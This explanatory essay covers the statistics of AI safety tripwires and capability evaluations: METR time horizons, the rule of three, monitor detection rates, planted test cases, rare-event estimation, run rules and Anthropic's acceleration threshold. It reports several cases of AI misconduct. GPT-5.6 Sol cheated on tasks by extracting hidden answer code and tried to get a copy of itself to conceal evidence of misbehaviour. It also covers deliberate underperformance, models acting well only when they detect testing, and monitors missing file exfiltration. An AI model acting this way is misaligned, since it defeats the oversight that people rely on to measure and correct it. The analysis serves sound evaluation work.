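Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) described the suite as having about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with no task longer than 30 hours. METR calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling families, then tasks, then attempts, which accounts for tasks being related. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

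A wide interval can still be precise enough to support a risk judgment. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

The intervals grew much wider as models approached the end of the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.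 A trigger set at 20 hours would therefore depend on measurements that METR considers unreliable.

A shortage of tasks was a problem earlier too. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, had only 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down and gave it an estimated horizon of 59 minutes.

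The choice of curve can make a better model look worse. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Its horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply. With a line at 10 hours, that improvement would have moved the model from above it to below it.

Equal ratios on the scale don't represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trigger set at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would give far less warning if that horizon were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

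METR encountered a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) obtained three results from the same runs.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
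| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

A trigger at 24 hours would fire under the other two methods but not under the standard one. None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

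METR's later work has moved away from a single number. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks over ten business days and was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, according to METR (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks may be closer to the real concern, but people have to score them, which adds another source of error.

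The same month, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra read the findings as showing that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. If "dramatic" meant a doubling, the interval would extend well to either side of the threshold, and whether it counted as crossed would depend on whether someone had to prove that it had been crossed or that it had not.

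### Errors that more tasks don't fix

More tasks reduce random error but not bias, an error that pushes every result the same way, so a larger test can make a developer more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% and the line is at 50%, but the testers gave the model poor tools and it passes only 45% of tasks under their conditions. If the score is taken at face value, the trigger would fire 36% of the time on a 30-task test, by luck, but less than 0.1% of the time on a 1,000-task test. Demanding proof of safety doesn't solve this, because the chance of firing still falls from 86% on the smaller test to about 7% on the larger one.

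*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compared two kinds of error in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the intervals by 14%. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by an amount typical of the differences between individuals, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trigger based on the rate of improvement might therefore be more reliable than one based on the level, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks, which would distort the rate too.

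The size and even the direction of the bias in time horizons are in doubt, so evaluators can't easily correct for it by moving the line. METR estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though it can't exclude anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

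Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do, biases scores downwards. METR tries to limit it by using a small, separate set of tasks to choose tools and fix spurious failures before the main test.

Contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their answers in training, biases scores upwards. METR checked for it by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects a handful of tasks of a type the model is unusually good at. If so, the apparent bias was largely random error from using a small test.

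A model that recognises an evaluation may deliberately do badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning during testing, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. That check depends on the model reasoning candidly in writing. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

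Bias also weakens the case for combining tests. A model that holds back on one test will probably hold back on all ten. If holding back cut each test's detection rate from 80% to 10%, the rule requiring three of the ten to cross their lines would catch 7% of dangerous models instead of nearly all of them.

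## What a silent tripwire shows

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times on ordinary office tasks while a monitor watches for attempts to copy the model's files to an outside server, and the monitor never fires. To interpret this result, the developer needs to know how common attempts could be without one appearing in 3,000 runs, and whether the monitor would have caught one.

### The rule of three

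We assume for now that the monitor catches every attempt. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, because any higher value would produce at least one detection more than 95% of the time.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

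p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 3/3,000, so the model could still misbehave in 1 run in 1,000. The standard error formula for pass rates doesn't work here because it gives an error of zero when there are no incidents, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never happens.

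Developers do report zeros of this kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate as high as about 1 in 930.

A bound of 1 in 1,000 can still allow many incidents if a system is used far more often than it was tested. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but it should occur about 100 times in ten million uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs. Lowering it to one expected incident in ten million uses would take 30 million clean runs, three times the number of uses.

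Harmful answers are this rare in some models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been through safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

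The rule also holds only if the test runs resemble real use, and even small differences can matter. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword requests without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in eight million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. Thousands of clean runs with the original wording would not have revealed this.

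### What silence does to the probability of danger

If the monitor catches only 30% of attempts, the model can misbehave more often before anyone notices. The bound after n clean runs becomes 3 / (0.3 × n), which is 1 in 100 for 1,000 runs and 1 in 300 for 3,000.

The same weakness matters when the question is whether a model is dangerous at all. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and tests it with a trigger that has a 30% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The trigger stays silent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

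probability of danger after silence = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false alarm rate))

= (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

The prior is the probability before the test. One silent reading has lowered it by only five percentage points, because a dangerous model would have stayed silent 70% of the time anyway. With the same prior and false alarm rate, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

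| Detection rate | Probability of danger after one silent reading |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

More silent readings help if each gives the trigger a new chance to catch the danger. After five independent silent readings at a 30% detection rate, the probability that the model is dangerous would be about 4%. But if the trigger always catches 30% of dangerous models and never catches the other 70%, perhaps because those models recognise the test, repeating the test would give the same result every time and the probability would stay at 15%.

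The developer may not know whether the trigger works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has a 90% detection rate and a 50% chance that a programming mistake has disconnected it. Ten independent silent readings lower the probability of danger from 20% to about 12%, and further silent readings won't lower it much more, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the trigger is disconnected.

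A very long silence can be a warning. A working trigger with a 1% false alarm rate should produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 readings of harmless models. If the readings are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 23,000. A developer who gets none should suspect that the false alarm rate is lower than it thought, or that the trigger is not connected properly.

### What an alarm does to it

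Now suppose that a much better trigger fires. It has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and it monitors individual runs, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million runs:

| | Dangerous (100) | Harmless (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires (10,089)** | 90 | 9,999 |
| **Trigger silent (989,911)** | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or 0.9%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add ten true alarms and leave the share at about 1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones.

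An alarm from such a trigger would be a poor reason to halt a training run. The trigger can still be worth having, because an alarm makes danger about 90 times as likely. Suppose that each alarm starts an automatic second check with the same two rates, and that the two checks make independent mistakes. The second check covers about 1% of all runs and fires on 81 dangerous ones and 100 harmless ones, so 45% of its alarms are true. However, the pair catches only 81% of dangerous runs, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

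The independence matters. If both checks mistake legitimate security work for an attack, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

The formula for placing a threshold also applies to a single alarm. If the alarm has a 0.9% probability of being real, responding is worthwhile when a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. An automatic second check easily meets that condition, but a halt may not.

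### Planting cases to find the detection rate

All of these calculations need a detection rate, which cannot be estimated from a tripwire's record if no real case has ever occurred. With no dangerous cases to count, the rate is zero divided by zero. The record may look the same if there were several dangerous cases and the tripwire missed them all. Even a first confirmed catch would establish very little, because a tripwire that catches only 5% of dangerous cases has a 5% chance of catching the first one.

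Medical laboratories face a similar problem when a virus test keeps coming back negative. They check the test with a positive control, a sample they know contains the virus. If that comes back negative too, the test has failed. A developer can check a monitor the same way by writing a run in which a model copies files to an outside server and inserting it among the real ones. For a capability test, the developer can train a model to hide an ability it has and see whether the testers find it.

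If the trigger catches all 20 of 20 planted cases, the lower 95% bound on its detection rate is about 86%, the value of d for which d^20 = 0.05. The rule of three gives a similar bound of 85%, because it puts the miss rate at no more than 3/20. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 planted cases, all caught, and 99% would take 299. One miss among the 20 would lower the bound to 78%.

Testing a tripwire on twenty planted cases can be more informative than a long record without alarms, because the test gives an estimate of the detection rate. If the prior probability of danger is 20%, one silent reading lowers it to 3.4% when the detection rate is 86%, but only to 15% when the rate is 30%.

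However, planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Testers can plant only what they have thought of, and often they also designed the trigger. A scripted theft might be much cruder than anything a capable model would try. The 86% would then be a bound for crude thefts and might not hold for real ones. Angell and colleagues, who use an AI judge to label harmful answers, accept the related limitation that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour the judge doesn't recognise.

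Even easy planted cases can show whether a trigger is dead, because a disconnected monitor misses crude thefts too. In the example with a 50% chance of a dead trigger, catching one planted case would rule this out. One silent reading would then lower the probability of danger to 2.5%, which ten silent readings could not do without that catch.

Developers can also make the planted cases harder. A separate team could write them, grade them from crude to subtle, and earn a reward for each one that gets past the trigger. If the trigger catches every crude case but only 40% of subtle ones, the developer should use 40% or less in its calculations. Alternatively, the developer could discount the measured catch rate. If the trigger is half as likely to catch real cases as planted ones, 86% becomes 43%, and one silent reading leaves the probability of danger at about 13%. But nobody knows the right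 discount, and nobody can plant a kind of misbehaviour that no one has imagined. The objection is a good reason to distrust the 86%, but planting cases is still useful because a trigger that misses easy ones will hardly do better on hard ones.

### Tests that fall behind the models

A detection rate measured this year may not hold for next year's models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale and define the evaluators' estimate as the highest level that any test has detected. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

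The key quantity is test sensitivity, which is how readily the tests detect danger at each level of the scale. To find the chance that evaluators miss a crossing, one adds up the sensitivity over the stretch between the threshold and the model's true level. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the result is

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

With r = 0.5, the evaluators would miss a model one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a model five units past it 8% of the time. So a trigger that is very likely to fire eventually can still fire late.

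Bova and colleagues ran this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per period. Their weaker set of tests detected the crossing an average of 1.5 periods late. Tests four times as sensitive cut the average delay to 0.5 periods. Both averages exclude cases in which the tests never detected the crossing, which made up just under 10% of cases for the weaker set.

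They then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 beyond level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing rose to 40% for the weaker tests. For the stronger ones it rose from almost zero to only around 10%, because they usually detected the crossing before the model reached level 6. When the threshold was moved past level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. A high threshold is also risky, then, because it may lie where the tests are least sensitive.

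If evaluators spent all their money on tests beyond the threshold, they would see no rising trend as models approached it and would have little time to prepare a response. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and harder ones. They also warn that competition shortens the time available for testing, and that even with better tests, developers facing a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms.

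Their numbers are illustrative. They found it difficult to work out real sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Planting cases graded by difficulty would be one way to get such figures.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A tripwire records only whether something happened, not how close it came to happening. A model that refuses every version of a dangerous request in testing may still have come much closer to answering some than others.

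In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict behaviour that testers have not yet seen. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, without waiting for the model to write the sentence. They can therefore measure a chance of one in a million in a single pass.

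They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tripwire would almost certainly have stayed silent on the first 1,000 queries.

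Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk, which is the worse error for a safety decision, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

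Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

The researchers tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, because checking one against billions of queries would cost too much. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as testers. That assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics, or if a model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing.

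### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, the research non-profit from which METR separated, has worked on a more general version of the problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input would make a model produce a particular next word or word fragment. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the chosen output. They checked the estimates by running the model on about four billion random inputs.

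One approach was importance sampling, in which the tester samples from an altered source that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the higher frequency. Suppose 50 of 500 samples from the altered source show the event, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times as likely under the altered source as under the real one. Each then counts as a thousandth of an event, so the estimate is 50 / 500 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

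The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding the event. The tester records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical pattern to it, and calculates how often that pattern would produce the event. In the better of two versions, Wu and Hilton split the activity on each input into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them across inputs. From 1,000 inputs, this gives a million artificial combinations.

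Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation. Both beat ordinary sampling, although the simpler version of activation extrapolation barely did. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. But activation extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the procedure guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. They can still depend on each other in ways that bias the estimate.

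These models were tiny, with at most four layers, and the event was a single piece of text. Work in 2026 has moved closer to real failures, mostly through importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled harmful answers from this unsafe version, and reweighted them. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

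Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more common by reversing the effect of safety training. In their main example, they trained a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information, and 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. They then reversed the change that training had made to the model's word probabilities, going far enough that failures became frequent, and extrapolated from those results to estimate the unaltered model's failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method needed about 1,000 labelled runs to estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. Failures from the altered models could also be planted to test a monitor, and would probably resemble the model's own mistakes more closely than failures scripted by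 a tester.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rarest events so far, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability that low with a 10% standard error. The paper's method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word or word fragment, and the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

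Importance sampling can also fail silently. If the altered model finds only one of several routes to a failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the sample can show no problem even when whole routes are missing. They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by making small changes to outputs, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Those events do occur, with known probabilities, so a tester who concluded from the lack of examples that they never happen would have been wrong.

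All of these 2026 methods need access to a model's weights or its full word probabilities, which developers have and outside evaluators often lack. They also depend on the inputs testers choose. A model could misbehave only when given a signal that nobody can produce yet, such as the factors of a number too large for today's computers to factorise. The estimated probability of misbehaviour would then be close to zero, which would be correct for the inputs tested.

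## Requiring several extreme readings in a row

A developer whose trigger gives too many false alarms can build a better test, or keep the same test and act only when the alarm repeats. For example, the invented hacking trigger at the start fired only after two extreme readings in a row. Requiring repetition is easy to add to a rule, and it removes flukes very effectively if the readings are independent. But it also delays the response to a real danger, sometimes by years.

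### How long a run takes to appear

Call a reading extreme if it reaches the threshold. Suppose each reading is extreme with probability p, independently of the others, and let W(k) be the average number of readings before k extreme ones in a row. The trigger must first see k − 1 in a row, which takes W(k − 1) readings on average. The next reading completes the run with probability p. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again:

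W(k) = W(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × W(k)

Solving for W(k) gives (W(k − 1) + 1) / p. Since W(0) is zero, W(1) is 1/p, W(2) is 1/p + 1/p², and in general

W(k) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^k = (1 − p^k) / (p^k × (1 − p))

Statisticians call this average wait the average run length. The table shows it for a harmless model that gives an extreme reading 5% of the time and a dangerous one that does so half the time.

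| Extreme readings required in a row | Harmless model (p = 0.05) | Dangerous model (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 readings | 2 readings |
| 2 | 420 readings | 6 readings |
| 3 | 8,420 readings | 14 readings |

Requiring three extreme readings in a row instead of one makes false alarms 421 times rarer and detection seven times slower. This is an excellent tradeoff for a monitor that takes a reading every minute. The developer would have a false alarm about every six days instead of every 20 minutes, and would detect a real danger after 14 minutes instead of two.

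### When readings are few

Suppose the trigger uses a capability test that the developer runs six times a year. Fourteen readings then take two years and four months. In any one year, a dangerous model has only a 31% chance of giving three extreme readings in a row, because 20 of the 64 equally likely sequences of six readings contain such a run.

Much of that loss comes from requiring consecutive readings. A k-out-of-m rule fires when at least k of the last m readings are extreme, so one ordinary reading doesn't reset the count. The next table gives the chance that each rule fires at least once in a year of six readings.

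| Rule | Harmless model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reading | 26% | 98% |
| Two in a row | 1.2% | 67% |
| Three in a row | 0.05% | 31% |
| Two of any three successive readings | 2.1% | 80% |
| Any three of the six | 0.2% | 66% |

Requiring any three of the six detects almost as many dangerous models as requiring two in a row, with about a fifth of the false alarms. The only good reason I can think of to prefer the consecutive version here is that it's easier to explain.

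Hospital monitors produce far too many alarms. In a study published in 2009, Görges and colleagues had an observer record 1,214 alarms during 200 hours in an intensive care unit. Staff ignored or silenced 41% of them and did not respond to another 36%. Many of these unproductive alarms stopped by themselves, so the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay before each alarm sounded would have removed half of them, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. The delay is a persistence requirement that makes staff wait at most 19 seconds longer. An AI developer that tests every two months and requires three extreme readings in a row would have to wait at least four months after the first one.

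### Readings that depend on one another

The figures so far assume independence, which AI evaluations rarely have. Suppose that an extreme reading follows another extreme reading with probability r. A given set of k readings is then all extreme with probability

p × r^(k − 1)

At p = 0.05 and r = 0.6, three in a row has a probability of 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.8%. Under independence it would be 0.0125%, so the run is 144 times likelier. If each reading depends only on the one before it, the average waits for a false alarm become:

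| Extreme readings required in a row | Independent readings | Dependent readings (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 2 | 420 | 79 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 135 |

Extreme readings now come in clusters with longer gaps between them, so the wait for a single one has grown. But once a cluster has begun, requiring a second and third extreme reading adds little to the wait. Three in a row is only about three times as rare as one, instead of 421 times as rare.

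AI readings depend on one another, partly because successive models usually take the same tests, so leaked answers or a lenient marking scheme can raise every score. Successive versions of a model during training also share most of what they have learned, and a developer's next model often comes from similar data and methods. Requiring several extreme readings in a row filters out luck that varies between readings, such as which attempts happened to succeed, but an error that carries over from one reading to the next will easily meet the requirement.

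Dependence between readings also shortens the delay that the rule causes. Suppose a dangerous model's first reading has a 50% chance of being extreme, and each extreme reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Three readings will then all be extreme 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the readings were independent. When dependence is strong in both directions, a three-in-a-row rule behaves much like a rule that needs one reading, with less protection against false alarms and less delay than independent readings would give. Different tests, written by different people, would provide more independent evidence than repeating the same test, and the developer could run them all in the same week.

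### Extra conditions and extra ways to fire

Factories have used such rules for much longer than AI companies. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) traces the subject back to Shewhart's 1931 control chart, which plots a measurement over time and marks limits on either side of its normal value. If the limits are three standard deviations from that value and the readings follow a bell curve, about one reading in 370 falls outside them by chance.

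Engineers later added run rules to the chart. One fires when two of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations out on the same side, another when four of five lie more than one standard deviation out, and a third when eight in a row fall on the same side of the centre. Champ and Woodall calculated in 1987 that adding all three cuts the average number of readings between false alarms from about 370 to about 92.

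Their result differs from the first table, where requiring runs made false alarms much rarer, because runs are used differently in the two cases. In the first table, the trigger fires only if the extreme readings repeat, whereas on the control chart a single reading past the outer limit still sounds the alarm and a run is an additional way to set it off. Engineers accept the additional false alarms because run rules detect small, lasting shifts that would take a long time to produce one very extreme reading. A safety policy that mentions a "sustained" rise should therefore specify whether the rise is necessary for an alarm or is one of several possible causes.

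### Using the size of each reading

All of these rules classify each score only as extreme or ordinary, ignoring how extreme it is. In the earlier example of the 100-question test, harmless models averaged 40 and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10. About 5% of harmless models score above 56.5. If the trigger needs three independent scores above that line, it fires on 26% of dangerous models in three readings. A trigger that uses the moving average of the same three scores fires on 42%, with its line set at about 61 to give the same false alarm rate.

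A moving average has the weakness that one very large error can carry it over the line, whereas no single reading can satisfy a rule that needs three. It also forgets everything older than its window. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence instead:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − reference value)

The natural reference value here is 50, halfway between the two averages. Harmless scores mostly pull the total back to zero, while dangerous ones raise it by about 10 points each. Suppose the trigger fires at a total of 37 and the scores are 62, 54, 63, 55 and 61. The total goes to 12, 16, 29, 34 and 45, so the trigger fires on the fifth reading. A rule that requires two consecutive readings above 56.5 would not fire on these scores.

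By a standard approximation, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about as rarely as the three-in-a-row rule, around once in 8,400 independent readings. It detects the dangerous model after four or five readings on average, compared with about eight for the three-in-a-row rule. But setting up the CUSUM requires a rough estimate of how dangerous models score, and dependence between readings makes its false alarms more frequent, as it does for the three-in-a-row rule.

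An average run length can also hide a bad rule. Imagine a trigger that fires on the first reading half the time and otherwise waits until the 1,999th. Its average run length is 1,000, but it is nearly useless. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2024, rule this out. An e-detector is a running score that starts at zero and cannot go below it. While nothing is wrong, its expected value at whatever moment someone stops watching is no more than the expected number of readings taken. If the trigger fires when the score reaches b, then

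average run length ≥ b

chance of a false alarm within the first t readings ≤ t / b

The imaginary trigger does not provide the second guarantee. Ramdas proves that a similar bound holds when people use the results to decide how long to keep watching, and that every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to some e-detector. The bound suits evaluators because they tend to run more tests when an early result worries them.

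One simple e-detector adds 1 to the old score, then multiplies the result by 10 after an extreme reading or by 0.526 after an ordinary one. If a harmless model gives extreme readings 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the average score never exceeds the number of readings. Starting from zero, three extreme readings in a row take the score to 10, 110 and 1,110. A trigger set at 1,000 would fire on the third, and its chance of a false alarm in the first six readings is at most 0.6%. If an ordinary reading followed the second extreme one, the score would fall to about 58, and two more extreme readings would set off the trigger.

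The theory doesn't require independent readings, but the developer still has to choose multipliers that average no more than 1 whatever the previous readings were. If an extreme reading from a harmless model is followed by another 60% of the time, the multiplier after the first can be at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. Three extreme readings in a row then take the score to 10, 18 and 32, far below 1,000. An e-detector can allow for dependence only if the developer has a realistic idea of how strong it is.

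### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

It can be hard to define what counts as a reading, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

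Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, and that AI automating research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough unless progress also doubled.

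Under the policy, progress must be double two baselines to trigger the alarm. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. The three-generation requirement applies only to that baseline, so the alarm doesn't need several readings in a row, and a forecast can trigger it.

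Averaging the baseline over several generations in a row makes the trigger more sensitive, because one unusually large gain in the past raises the threshold less. Suppose the threshold is twice the baseline, and four generations of equal length showed gains of 14, 16, 30 and 12 points a year. If the baseline were the single fastest generation, progress would have to reach 60 points a year. The fastest three in a row averaged 20, so 40 is enough.

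### The slope ratio for Mythos Preview

The first serious reading came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, under an earlier version of the policy that also used a doubling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced a measure called the slope ratio. To calculate it, Anthropic first combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using a method adapted from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale.

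Anthropic then plots the scores of its own models against time, leaving out any model that did not set a new high. It picks a break point, fits a straight line to the models on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores have been rising twice as fast since the break. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break point and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

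The range is wide because the later line rests on so little data. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on one step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview two months later. The old trend was about 13.6 points a year, or 2.3 points in two months, so an error of 2.3 points in one score would be enough to double the apparent rate over that step. Anthropic acknowledged that the Mythos Preview score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

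Trying several break points, like running several tests, makes an extreme result more likely to appear by chance. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, warns that a threshold calibrated for one date chosen in advance may give too many false alarms when an analyst searches many dates and keeps the largest result. The problem is limited here because the three fits use nearly the same models and are far from independent. Anthropic reported the whole range, but anyone using the 4.3 alone would have to allow for the search.

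Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. The research tasks Anthropic had once used to rule out the danger no longer helped, because recent models passed nearly all of them. The company also gave four reasons to think the bend in the trend was not a doubling caused by AI.

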